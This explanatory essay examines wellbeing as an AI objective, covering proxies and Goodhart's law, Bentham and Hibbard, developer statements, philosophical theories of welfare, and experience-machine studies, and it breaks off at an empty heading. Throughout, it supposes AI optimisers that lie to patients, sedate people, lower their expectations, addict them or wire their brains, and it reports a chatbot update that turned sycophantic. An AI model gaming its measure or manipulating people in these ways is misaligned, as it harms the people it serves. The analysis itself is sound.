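# Maximising human wellbeing as an AI objective: how it can turn into short-term pleasure, and why flourishing is hard to define

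## What a wellbeing objective is and how it can go wrong

A wellbeing objective directs an AI system to make people's lives go better. Wellbeing, which philosophers also call "welfare", is how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well Being* defines it as what is good for a person in itself, not only as a means to something else. Writers on machine ethics have proposed such objectives for machines far more capable than people, and the companies that make today's chatbots describe their aims in similar terms.

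To maximise wellbeing, a machine needs something it can count. The easiest things to count are signs of how good a person feels at the moment, such as a smile, a thumbs-up or another minute of watching. A system that becomes very good at increasing these signs may leave people pleased for now but worse off over their lives, even though its designers sincerely wanted to improve wellbeing.

### Objectives, targets and proxies

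An objective is a rule that gives each possible outcome a numerical score, so that a system can compare outcomes and aim for the one with the highest score. A route planner's objective might be based on travel time, with shorter trips scoring higher. When outcomes are uncertain, the system multiplies each outcome's score by its probability, adds up the results for each available action, and takes the action with the highest total.

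*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* distinguishes two forms an objective can take. A reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error, tries to maximise expected reward, where reward is a signal it receives after acting. A utility function assigns value to states of the world. This difference matters greatly for wellbeing because a sensor or rater has to produce the reward signal, so the learner succeeds whenever the sensor or rater registers success. A utility function could in principle refer directly to people's lives, if anyone knew how to write one.

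Human wellbeing is hard to specify as an objective for an AI system. Philosophers still disagree about what it consists in, and hedonist, desire and objective list theories give different answers. The feelings involved are private, and most of the wellbeing at stake lies in the future when the system has to act. *Happiness*, a section of an online AI safety textbook, cites Paul Bloom's estimate that a seventy-year life holds about half a billion waking moments of three seconds each. A function for everyone would have to cover billions of such lives. Its designers would also have to decide how much pain from studying or exercising is worth bearing for later happiness, how much weight to give future people's happiness, and how much risk to take with any of it.

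So designers give the optimiser a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. Researchers have already built some, which they call wellbeing functions. *Happiness* describes one model that learned to rank video clips by pleasantness, and another that learned from human annotators to rate short written scenarios. The text model gives −6 to touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger, which Amazon's assistant Alexa once suggested to a ten-year-old girl who had asked for a challenge. A filter using that score could have blocked the suggestion. The same model gives −4.6 to pulling a lever that diverts a train from three people to one, and −7.9 to leaving the lever alone. That ordering may well be right, but both scores are predictions of how people would rate a very short story, and neither comes from counting deaths or lost years.

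How much the gap between proxy and target matters depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how widely a system searches for ways to raise its proxy. Suppose a nurse tries four ways of greeting a patient and keeps the one that gets the biggest smile. The smile is a poor measure of the patient's wellbeing, but little can go wrong because none of the four greetings does any harm. If a program instead composes a million greetings, tries them out and keeps the one that gets the biggest smile, that greeting may well be a lie about the patient's test results. If the program can also adjust the patient's sedatives, the search is wider as well as harder. The measure hasn't changed, but a stronger search finds more of the cases where a bigger smile doesn't mean greater wellbeing. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises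 it.

None of this pressure comes from a theory of wellbeing. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* distinguishes the question of what wellbeing consists in from the question of whether we ought always and only to maximise it. Designers who instruct an AI to maximise wellbeing answer both questions, though they may have debated only the first.

### From Bentham's calculus to chatbots

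The idea of maximising wellbeing as a quantity is much older than computers. Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English philosopher and legal reformer, set out a procedure for it in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. The value of a pleasure or pain to a single person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity (how near in time it is). Judging an act also involves fecundity, the chance that the feeling leads to more of the same kind, purity, the chance that it does not lead to the opposite kind, and extent, the number of people it reaches. The legislator starts with one person, values each pleasure and pain that the act produces, both at first and later, and subtracts the pains from the pleasures. He then does the same for everybody else concerned and adds up the results. Bentham did not expect anyone to follow the full procedure before every decision,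 but he thought a judgement became more exact the closer it came to doing so.

The same chapter contains what now looks like an early example of a proxy. Bentham argues that an estate in land is valuable because of the pleasures it lets its owner produce and the pains it lets him avert. Yet people judge its value by how long the owner will have it, how certain he is to get it, and how soon. They leave out the intensity, fecundity and purity of the pleasures, because these depend on what a particular owner will do with the land. Someone who set out to maximise the value of his estates would therefore be maximising only the part of Bentham's list that a stranger can estimate.

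About two centuries later, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed basing machines' values on human happiness. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because laws are always ambiguous, and he worried that a super-intelligent machine would look for loopholes as a lawyer might. He wanted machines to have emotions that would guide their learning, above all unconditional love for humans. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforces a machine's behaviour and human unhappiness discourages it. The recogniser's output would therefore be a proxy for happiness, the intended target. One critic asked whether such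 a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) rejected this charge, and the blog post *Magical Categories* took it up again.

Hibbard's column goes beyond smiles and has machines learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and use those predictions as values. It warns against using a single number such as average human happiness, which might reward a machine for behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. A follow-up paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, addresses rewards that arrive long after the behaviour that earned them. Machines would simulate the future to balance immediate gratification against the best long-term happiness of humans, much as humans do for themselves. The comparison with humans is not very reassuring, because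 *Happiness* lists procrastination, overeating and drink among the ways people get this balance wrong.

In his 2001 column, Hibbard thought it could be dangerous for machines to want human company, so he suggested rewarding them when humans want theirs. They would then try to attract people without forcing themselves on anyone. Any company that counts return visits to its product as a success now has roughly the same incentive.

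OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a developer choosing among such measures. The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign it worked. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, though a habit the user regrets would produce the same figure. The company admits that an update earlier that year made the model too agreeable. It withdrew the update and says it is getting better at measuring long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

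Anthropic trains its model Claude using a long document that sets out the company's aims, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It asks the model to give appropriate weight to a user's long-term flourishing and not just to immediate interests. Flourishing means a whole life going well in several respects, such as health, relationships, meaning and competence, as well as feeling. The document says it is easy to create technology that serves people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment, and it treats reliance on the model as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. It offers guidance for judgement, with no number to maximise, and includes wellbeing alongside the user's requests, deeper goals and autonomy. It also concedes that the model's behaviour may not always match the guidance. Both companies are stating intentions, and neither text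 offers evidence that users' lives have gone better.

### Three things called hedonism

The word "hedonistic" has three different meanings, and confusing them makes it look easier to argue against a machine that pursues pleasure than it is.

Prudential hedonism is the theory that how well a person's life goes depends only on the balance of pleasure over pain across the whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* defines pleasure broadly, to include contentment, love, relief and tranquillity. Folk hedonism is the habit of chasing pleasure with no particular regard for one's own future or for other people. Researchers also use pleasure as a measure, recording how good people feel because that is easy to ask about or observe. An economist who runs a mood survey need not be a hedonist in either sense.

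Prudential hedonism does not imply the folk hedonist's habit of chasing immediate pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* uses the example of an exam, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. A student can go to a party tonight, worth 5 units of pleasure, or study, worth −2. Passing the exam would bring her 20 units over the following years, and studying raises her chance of passing by 60 percentage points, so the total value of studying is −2 + 0.6 × 20 = 10 units. A folk hedonist goes to the party, while someone using Bentham's calculus studies. But if the calculation only counts pleasure up to midnight, the party still scores 5 and studying scores −2, so the same theory of value recommends the party. The recommendation changes because of the cut-off, which is not part of prudential hedonism.

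The Cyrenaics, hedonists who followed Aristippus in ancient Greece, recommended immediate pleasures with little or no regard for consequences. Their reasons are obscure, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy links the advice to their scepticism, since they may have thought present bodily pleasure was what one could be surest of. If so, their focus on the present came from a view about knowledge, and a hedonist who thinks the future is fairly predictable can reject their advice. On the encyclopedia's reading, Bentham's propinquity, or a pleasure's nearness in time, matters because it affects how likely the pleasure is to arrive, though it can seem to make a pleasure worth more merely for being near. On this reading, only intensity and duration have value in themselves for a person.

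A prudential hedonist cares about the total pleasure over a lifetime, so the theory doesn't support using momentary pleasure as a measure either. The student's mood at her desk is a misleading sign of her lifetime total.

### Narrowing the content and shortening the horizon

The midnight cut-off is one way for a wellbeing objective to shrink. It can also lose some of the things that make a life good, and the two losses are independent of each other. Suppose, as a simplification, that wellbeing is a sum over the parts of a good life and over time:

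W = Σₜ Σₖ wₖ gₖ(t)

Here gₖ(t) is how well part k of a person's life (pleasure, health, friendship, knowledge and so on) is going at time t, and wₖ is how much that part matters. Many philosophers doubt that wellbeing can be added up this way, but the formula makes it easy to see what an objective can leave out. Narrowing the content sets every weight to zero except the one on pleasure. Shortening the horizon stops the sum at the end of the day or the session, or gives later periods very little weight. Together, these changes reduce the objective to short-term pleasure.

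An AI can reduce wellbeing to pleasure without focusing on the short term. Suppose a retired teacher asks an assistant to plan the rest of her life for the most enjoyment. The assistant protects her savings, her sleep and her knees. It also tells her to give up the village history she has been writing for ten years, because the archive work is mostly tedious and she would enjoy gardening more over the decades. The plan covers the rest of her life but leaves out something she may care about more than enjoyment.

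A wellbeing objective can become too short-term even when it measures more than pleasure. For example, a coaching app might score each week on mood, sleep, friendships and sense of competence. One user starts evening classes in nursing. He sleeps less, sees his friends less and feels stupid, so every score falls. The app suggests that he quit because its scores leave out the years after the course.

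An example that combines both is a babysitter whose pay depends on how cheerful the children look when their parents get home. The babysitter can make them look cheerful with just sweets and cartoons.

A prudential hedonist can accept the teacher's plan, because on that theory the history of the village matters only for the pleasure it brings, but must reject the app's advice if nursing would make the man happier in the long run. So whether narrowing is a mistake depends on which theory of wellbeing is true, while shortening is a mistake on any theory that counts the whole life. They also need different fixes. Adding a friendship score to a weekly measure still leaves out next year, and surveying people's moods for thirty years won't show whether they finished the book.

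### Changing the person

A system could avoid both losses and still raise its score in a way few designers have in mind, by changing the person instead of their circumstances. This is possible because a person's wellbeing depends partly on what they want, expect and mind. Suppose a man hates his two-hour commute. An assistant might find him a job nearer home, or it might get him to stop minding the commute by lowering what he expects of his evenings or persuading him to take a sedative.

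Changing people is not wrong in itself; schools and therapists do it. The hedonist Epicurus recommended changing one's own desires as the route to happiness. He thought desires for luxuries would eventually outstrip anyone's means, so his followers trained themselves to want only the basics, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But they undertook the training themselves and knew what it was for. An optimiser has no incentive to seek that kind of agreement unless someone writes it into the objective. The extreme case is wireheading, in which a system produces pleasure by acting directly on the brain. *Happiness* suggests a powerful AI might do this if its task were to increase happiness.

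An AI could raise a person's reported wellbeing by lowering his expectations. Measuring a broader list of goods does not prevent this, because a person who has learned to expect little of friends may report excellent friendships. Measuring wellbeing over a longer period can strengthen the incentive to lower expectations. Finding someone a better job helps until the firm moves, whereas lowering his expectations could keep his scores up for forty years.

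## What makes a life go well: the rival theories and what each would tell a maximiser

Whether an assistant harms a man by lowering his expectations depends on what wellbeing is. If it is feeling good, and he feels better for the next forty years, he is better off. If it is getting what he wanted before the assistant lowered his expectations, he is probably worse off. If close friends are good for him whether or not he misses them, an assistant that teaches him to do without them has made his life worse, however content he is.

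The philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into three kinds in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils that person's desires. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Most later writers keep this division and add hybrids, which combine parts of more than one theory.

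Philosophers disagree widely about what wellbeing is. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 of the 7,685 invited academics completed. Of the roughly 970 who answered the question on wellbeing, 53.2% accepted or leaned towards an objective list theory, 18.6% desire satisfaction and 12.7% hedonism, while 20.1% gave another answer. (The figures add up to more than 100% because people could pick several.) The respondents publish in English and mostly belong to the analytic tradition. The Happier Lives Institute also points out that there are too many variants to speak of "the" objective list theory, so two people in the 53.2% may have quite different lists in mind.

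### Hedonism

For a prudential hedonist, health, money and friends matter only because of the pleasure they bring and the pain they prevent. The best argument for this view starts from experience, since someone with a migraine doesn't need a theory to know that it is bad for her. Hedonists can also explain what the other supposed goods have in common. People usually enjoy friendship, music and finding things out, and it is hard to see what someone who never enjoys them gets from them.

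Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is, and the definition a machine used would change its behaviour. Parfit rejects narrow hedonism, the view that pleasure and pain are two distinctive kinds of experience. A cold drink after a run and the news that a daughter has passed her exams are both pleasant, but they don't feel alike. On the alternative, preference hedonism, an experience is good for someone if he prefers having it to not having it. *What is a Good Life?*, a set of teaching notes, mentions Parfit's example of Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers because he preferred to think clearly in pain. A machine built on narrow hedonism would have given Freud the painkillers anyway, while one built on preference hedonism would have let him refuse them.

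John Stuart Mill, Bentham's best-known successor, thought Bentham's sum measured the quantity of pleasure but left out its quality. He argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that one pleasure is higher than another if nearly everyone who knows both well would refuse to give it up for any amount of the other. He expected these people to favour the pleasures of intellect, imagination and moral feeling over bodily ones.

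Critics argue that if the judges prefer poetry because it is more pleasant, then quality is just more quantity, which Bentham had already counted. If they prefer it for some other reason, then something besides pleasantness makes a life better, and Mill's view is no longer hedonism. Mill's test might appeal to engineers because it turns value into comparisons that human judges can make. But a machine that applied "any amount" literally would give up all the picnics and warm baths in a person's life for one more hour of poetry.

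Cruel pleasures are another difficulty for hedonists, who have to say that a sadist benefits from enjoying his victim's pain. Hedonists reply with the case of a universe containing only one sadist, whose sole enjoyment comes from falsely believing that other people are in torment. Taking that enjoyment away doesn't obviously improve anything, which suggests that sadism is wrong because it harms victims. The reply is reasonable for one sadist, but if a machine maximises the sum of everybody's pleasure, torturing a victim will raise the total when enough spectators enjoy it.

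A literal maximiser of lifetime pleasure would look for whatever produces the most pleasure for the least effort, and we have no reason to expect that to be a career, a marriage or a garden. Drugs or a convincing simulation might well take less effort. The most famous argument against hedonism is about whether people would lose anything by living this way.

### The experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick described the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and again in *The Examined Life* (1989). It can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back, and once inside you don't remember plugging in. In the 1989 version, the choice is for the rest of your life. Friendly, trustworthy aliens provide the machines, and everyone else can use one too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether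 you would plug in.

The argument from this story to the falsity of hedonism has more steps than most retellings give it. Putting together the accounts in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* and by Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, it goes like this:

1. If hedonism is true, a life in the machine with more pleasure is better for you than a real life with less.
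2. Even when they set aside their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer the real life.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake, and not only for the pleasure it brings.
4. The best explanation of its mattering to so many people for its own sake is that it is good for them in itself.
5. So something besides pleasure is good for people in itself, and hedonism is false.

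Step 1 follows from hedonism as long as the machine works and the person inside is still you. Some philosophers doubt the second condition, because making an ordinary man believe he is a great novelist might require erasing so much of his memory that the machine replaces him with somebody else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this objection as a refusal to accept the terms of the thought experiment, which implicitly guarantee that the person survives. That reply is fair for a thought experiment, but nobody could guarantee survival in a real machine that rewrote people's memories.

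Step 4 is weaker than it looks. Many people value wealth, but that doesn't mean there is anything wrong with someone who doesn't. Hedonists also have their own explanation of why people value reality for its own sake. Roger Crisp, a present-day defender of hedonism, appeals to the old observation that people who aim directly at pleasure tend to miss it. Someone who thinks her book matters will become absorbed in it and enjoy writing it more than someone who writes for the enjoyment. If so, we would expect happy people to care about things other than happiness even if hedonism were true. This reply protects the theory, but it implies that our convictions about what matters are useful rather than accurate. A hedonistic machine might then have reason to encourage those convictions in its users without sharing them.

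Steps 2 and 3 are claims about what people choose and why, so experimenters can test them.

### What the experiments found

Most people turn down the machine as Nozick described it. Dan Weijers gave the 1974 story to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013). In the PhilPapers Survey, 76.9% of philosophers would not enter, 13.3% would, and 9.7% gave another answer. The philosophers' answers are not really independent evidence, because textbooks taught the story for decades as a refutation of hedonism.

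Some people choose reality for reasons that don't count against hedonism. About a third of the students who refused the machine in Weijers's study relied on something the thought experiment rules out, such as the machine breaking down. A study by Guido Löhr found similar mistakes among 39% of the laypeople who chose reality and 46% of the philosophers. Other students in Weijers's study said they had responsibilities to their families.

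Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the story by asking American students to imagine that they were already in a machine and to say whether they wanted to leave. Twenty-four students answered each version. In one version, their real selves were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 87% chose to stay in the machine. In another, they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 50% chose to stay. In a third, they were told only that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, and 59% chose to stay.

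The prison result, which some accounts quote on its own, is the least informative, because anyone who cares at all about pleasure has a good reason to avoid prison. The Monaco result is more interesting because half the group turned down the artist's life, even though it offers reality and presumably a good deal of pleasure too. Neither a love of pleasure nor a love of reality explains that very well. De Brigard attributes it to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, which would also explain why people in Nozick's original story decline to enter the machine. But the group had only 24 students, so the true figure could easily be 20 points higher or lower. Someone who leaves the machine also loses everybody he knows, and wanting to keep them need not be a bias.

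Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. In August 2012 he gave four marketing and philosophy classes survey sheets that each described one of seven scenarios. In the one that best removed the bias, a stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and Weijers asked the students which would be best for Boris himself. About 55% said the machine, compared with 16% who said they would plug in themselves in Nozick's scenario.

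That is a jump of about 40 points. *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of workshop slides by Weijers (2018), attributes 16 points to removing irrelevant details from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and another 12 to giving Boris no status quo to preserve. So status quo bias, which gets most of the attention, explains less than a third of the change, unless choosing for a stranger also works by weakening that bias.

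The slides also report a test of how much relationships matter. Weijers offered 140 Americans, recruited online, a personal machine that would give them enhanced versions of everyone they loved, and 42% thought they should accept. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into their own machines, the share who would accept rose to 68%. This could mean that people want real relationships more than they want reality in general. A hedonist can also explain the result, because reality is much less pleasant without your family and friends.

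Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris gets far more pleasure in the machine in Weijers's story, so someone could think that reality is good in itself and still send him there, just as someone who values honesty might lie to save a life. Rowland therefore gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them (90%) chose reality.

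A sensible hedonist could also have chosen the real life, so this result isn't decisive. Suppose she is 95% sure that reality adds nothing to a life, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it adds 10 units of wellbeing. If both lives contain equal pleasure, the real one is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units more in expectation, so she should choose it. Critics call this the freebie problem, because the participants could have reality without giving anything up. Rowland's survey also had no box for "it makes no difference". In their comments, only one of the 73 said they would have ticked it, and most explained that reality matters in itself. The comments make the missing box a less serious problem than the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, but they don't show how much pleasure anyone would give up for reality.

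After these experiments, the experience machine no longer works as a decisive argument against hedonism, but the results don't give hedonists much support either. If pleasure is all that counts, the machine is clearly best for Boris, yet about 45% of Weijers's students chose reality for him. Weijers concludes that his revised scenario gives no strong evidence either way. The scenario closest to what a crude pleasure maximiser would build got the least support. Inglis (2021) described a future in which every sentient being is permanently plugged into a machine that produces a heroin-like high with no virtual world attached. Only 5.3% of participants at a Chinese university called this a good future that we should want. They may have been thinking about morality, or imagining boredom that the machine would prevent, so the figure is not a reliable test of hedonism. A developer who wanted public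 consent for machines like these could also get very different answers depending on how it worded the question.

### Desire theories

Suppose a mother has to choose between two situations. In one, her child is alive and happy but she believes he is dead. In the other, he is dead but she believes he is alive and happy. Many parents would choose the first, though it would make them miserable. Desire theorists take this preference at face value. They hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that the world is as she wants it to be, even if she doesn't feel satisfied or know that it is, and badly to the extent that it isn't. Stronger desires count for more.

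The best argument for the view is that it lets people decide what is good for them. It also explains why plugging in would be bad for most of us, because we want to write a real poem and have real friends. But a desire theorist has to say that the machine is best for someone who wants nothing else.

A desire theory needs limits. If a man wants the galaxy to contain an even number of stars, it is odd to say that his life goes better if it does. Parfit's remedy is to count only desires about one's own life. The harder cases are strange things that people want for themselves. *The Elements of Well-Being* gives three examples from the literature: someone who wants a saucer of mud, someone who wants to count the blades of grass on the lawns along a street, and someone who wants to turn on as many radios as possible. Most readers don't think that getting these things would do these people any good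 if they wanted them for their own sake and got no enjoyment from them.

The usual reply is to count only informed desires, meaning what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts and thought clearly about them. This excludes a patient's desire for a drink she doesn't know is poisoned. It may not exclude the desire to count grass, because the grass counter could know everything about grass and still want to count it. It can also exclude too much. If I had tasted every wine in the world, I might no longer want the cheap red that I enjoy on Fridays, but it would be strange to conclude that the cheap red does me no good. Some desire theorists reject this reply and insist that counting grass really is good for the grass counter, however odd that seems.

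A literal maximiser of satisfied desires can raise the total by creating desires as well as by satisfying them. Wendell O'Brien describes the simplest version of the theory, on which all of a person's actual desires count. The best life is then one that has many strong desires and satisfies as many of them as possible. Parfit's example is a drug that is harmless, free and extremely addictive. With invented numbers, suppose an addict wakes every morning with a desire of strength 10 and satisfies it at once, for a total of 3,650 a year. A teacher has a desire of strength 8 each day and satisfies it three days in four. If unsatisfied desires are subtracted, her daily average is 8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 4, or 1,460 a year. On these numbers, the maximiser should addict the teacher, even though she finds the idea horrible.

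Desire theorists can avoid this by asking which whole life a person prefers, instead of adding up her cravings. The teacher would rather not spend her life as an addict, so addiction would be worse for her on this view, at least until the drug changes that preference. Desire theorists could also count only the desires she would have whatever the machine did, so that desires it creates don't add to the score. But that rule can also block changes that nobody objects to. A boy who wants to be a firefighter and would naturally grow up wanting to teach might have to become a firefighter, because he would want to teach in only one of his possible futures.

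A maximiser of informed desires would have less reason to sell drugs, but it would need to predict what an imaginary, perfectly informed version of each person wants. Nobody could check the prediction by asking the real person, because only the imaginary version's opinion counts. Desire theories were attractive because they let people decide for themselves what is good for them, and that advantage would be largely gone.

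Hedonism and desire theories may also be closer than they look. Heathwood argues in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* that pleasure is the subjective satisfaction of desire, so the most plausible versions of the two theories are the same. If only subjective satisfaction counts, falsely believing that you have what you want is as good for you as having it, and a maximiser could again choose a machine that simulates success. The experience machine is an objection to every theory on which only mental states matter, even if the theory doesn't mention pleasure.

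### Objective lists and perfectionism

On an objective list theory, several things are good for a person in themselves, whether or not she wants them. The list nearly always includes pleasure, and often friendship, knowledge, achievement and the appreciation of beauty. The main argument for such theories is that they are believable in cases where the others aren't. For example, suppose a woman lives a full and happy life, and a man in a tank receives a recording of her experiences with a small extra jolt of pleasure at the end. A hedonist has to say that his life is better, while a list theorist can say that hers is, because she had friends and wrote books and he didn't. The list also explains why addiction would be bad for the teacher and why counting grass does little good for anyone.

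Critics complain that a list is arbitrary because nothing explains why these items are on it. Some list theorists answer that a list with one item is no less arbitrary. Perfectionists try to explain what makes things good for people by appealing to the development or exercise of capacities central to human nature, such as reasoning and living with others. This view is usually traced to Aristotle. Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*, describe a closely related group of theories as eudaimonic, from the Greek word often translated as "flourishing". These theories define wellbeing as flourishing as a person, especially in goods such as virtue, friendship, intelligence and creativity.

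Perfectionists then have to say which capacities are central, and the list's author may only have replaced one arbitrary choice with another. Humans are unusually good at lying, for example, but few perfectionists think that lying more makes a life go better. Perfectionists also have trouble explaining why pain is bad, since a toothache is bad for you even if it doesn't impair your reasoning. They can add pleasure and the absence of pain as separate items, but then human nature no longer explains the whole list. A literal maximiser of human capacities might turn childhood into sixteen years of training and allow rest only where it improved performance.

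The most serious objection to any list is alienation. A hermit who loves solitude doesn't seem better off for having friends who keep interrupting it. If nothing on the list appeals to him, it is hard to believe that having it all makes his life good for him. List theorists can reply that pleasure and autonomy also belong on the list, so forcing company on the hermit takes away two goods to give him one. This reply fails if the list's author gives friendship enough weight, because a machine maximising the list would then force company on him anyway.

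Anyone who wants to build a list into a machine still has to decide who writes it and how much each item counts. Margolis and colleagues show how different the lists can be. Besides the goods on the eudaimonic list, they measured wealth, sex, beauty and social status, using what they call the Rich and Sexy Well-Being Scale. Asking the public doesn't remove the problem, because the list would depend on who was asked. When the researchers asked 252 people online for the six most important things they wanted in life, the most common answers involved family, happiness, health, love, money, and education and career. Spiritual goals rarely came up. A list based on that sample, two-thirds of it American, would give religion almost no weight, unlike one based on a monastery.

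The weights matter even when everyone accepts the items, because a small difference in weight can greatly change the life a maximiser chooses. Suppose a planner divides a person's sixteen waking hours between friends and study. Each hour produces one unit of friendship or knowledge, and friendship has a weight of 1.0 and knowledge 1.1. An even split scores 8 × 1.0 + 8 × 1.1 = 16.8. Studying all day scores 17.6, so the planner gives no time to friends. If knowledge had a weight of 0.9 instead, the planner would give no time to study.

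Diminishing returns would make the plan less extreme. If the value of each activity grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, the best plan under the first set of weights is about 8.8 hours of study and 7.2 with friends, and the second set reverses those figures. Most people would call both days reasonable. But the author now has to defend the square root as well as the weights, and define a unit of friendship. Some philosophers doubt that any exchange rate exists between knowing more physics and having one more friend. Without an exchange rate, there may be no single highest score for the machine to aim at.

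Hedonists have a smaller version of this problem, because they must weigh a short, intense pleasure against a long, mild one, and both against pain. A list theorist has to do all of that for one item and then compare it with the others.

### Hybrids

The hermit and the grass counter suggest a way of combining the theories. The hermit has something good but doesn't enjoy it, while the grass counter, if we now suppose he enjoys counting, enjoys something that isn't worth much. On the best-known hybrid theory, which Shelly Kagan has defended, wellbeing consists in enjoying what is worth enjoying, so neither the enjoyment nor the worthwhile thing is enough alone. A hybrid theorist can agree with the list theorist that the machine is a poor way to live, and with the hedonist that a miserable life can't be a very good one.

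For example, suppose we rate someone's enjoyment of an activity and the activity's worth from 0 to 10 each, and multiply the two to get her wellbeing from it. Delighted grass counting scores 10 × 0 = 0. Good friends whom the hermit can't stand score 0 × 8 = 0. The same friends score 5 × 8 = 40 for someone who enjoys them moderately.

The objection is that this seems too harsh on harmless fun. A hot bath surely does a tired nurse some good, even if it isn't a great achievement. A hybrid theorist can reply that all enjoyment counts for something, but enjoying worthwhile things counts for more. For example, we could multiply enjoyment by one plus the worth of the activity. An hour of delighted grass counting, with enjoyment of 10 and worth of 0, then scores 10, while an hour with friends, with enjoyment of 5 and worth of 8, scores 5 × 9 = 45. The bath now counts, but five hours of counting grass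 outweigh one with friends, and a machine that can easily supply worthless enjoyment will supply a lot of it. The hybrid theorist also needs a list of what is worth enjoying, which reopens the argument about who writes it.

A literal maximiser of enjoyed goods could raise a person's score by improving what she has or by increasing how much she enjoys it. Suppose a woman's work and friendships are worth 8 out of 10 and she enjoys them at 5. The simple formula multiplies the two, so her score is 40. Giving her the best possible work and friends would raise it to 50, while a pill that made her enjoy her present life at 10 would raise it to 80.

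Many people object less to such a pill than to a tank. Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 53% would accept an experience pill, compared with 29% for the experience machine. The pill leaves her perception of the world intact, so her friends are still real. But it can make her feelings unsuited to her situation, since she might also enjoy a funeral. A hybrid theorist can answer that enjoyment counts only when it responds to what is good about the thing enjoyed. That answer is sensible, but a maximiser that adopted it would have to measure why she enjoys something as well as how much.

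### Why flourishing is so hard to define

The theories agree about most ordinary lives, because people tend to want things that seem worthwhile and are usually pleased when they get them. Someone with a happy marriage and a job she likes and does well is doing fine on every theory above. The theories give different answers in unusual cases like those below. The desire column uses the simple version of the theory, which adds up actual desires.

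| Life or change | Hedonism | Desire satisfaction | Objective list | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy marriage and a good job | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Experience machine, for someone who wants a real life | Excellent | Poor | Poor apart from the pleasure | Poor |
| Counting grass, wanted but not enjoyed | Worthless | Good | Worthless | Worthless |
| Harmless addiction that brings little pleasure | Poor | Excellent | Poor | Poor |
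| Friends for a hermit who neither wants nor enjoys them | Worthless | Worthless | Good | Worthless |

Margolis and colleagues looked for the same pattern in survey data. They split wellbeing five ways: pleasant feeling, life satisfaction, fulfilled desires, eudaimonia, and the rich-and-sexy goods. Life satisfaction doesn't fit neatly into Parfit's scheme. Plant (2025) asks in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* whether it is a separate theory at all, and notes that philosophers barely discuss it. In three online studies of 504, 303 and 406 people, the five measures correlated highly, but generally not perfectly, even after the researchers corrected for measurement error. They describe people who could account for the difference, such as an underachieving sitcom fan who feels wonderful and has few friends, or a monk who whips himself and is completely satisfied with his life.

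Because the measures correlate highly, picking whichever is easiest would be fairly safe if the machine only chose among lives that people already lead. Suppose that pleasure and eudaimonia both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.8. People who score three standard deviations above average for pleasure will then score, on average, about 2.4 above average for eudaimonia, so picking the happiest people would mostly pick people who are flourishing in other ways too. But the correlation describes only the people in the sample, none of whom lived in an experience machine. A system that can invent new kinds of life is not restricted to the ones where pleasure and friendship occur together. If it is maximising one of them and can produce it more easily without the other, it has an incentive to leave the other out.

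This is also why "flourishing" is hard to define, though nearly everyone can recognise it. We learn the word from ordinary good lives, in which pleasure, success and friendship mostly arrive together, so we can't learn from those lives which ingredients matter in themselves or how much of one would make up for losing another. A definition precise enough for a machine has to answer these questions, so some theorists will reject it. If engineers could make our descendants blissful and completely passive, for example, a hedonist could call it the greatest gift in history, while most list theorists would say the engineers had taken away nearly everything worth having.

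## Adding up wellbeing over a life

Even if we knew which theory of wellbeing was true and could use it to score every moment of someone's life, we would still need a rule for combining those scores into one for the whole life. The obvious rule is to add them up. Hedonists have long relied on this rule, and it gives them a strong argument against chasing short-term pleasure. But an AI designer can easily break the rule without noticing, and some philosophers think it is wrong.

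### The area under the curve

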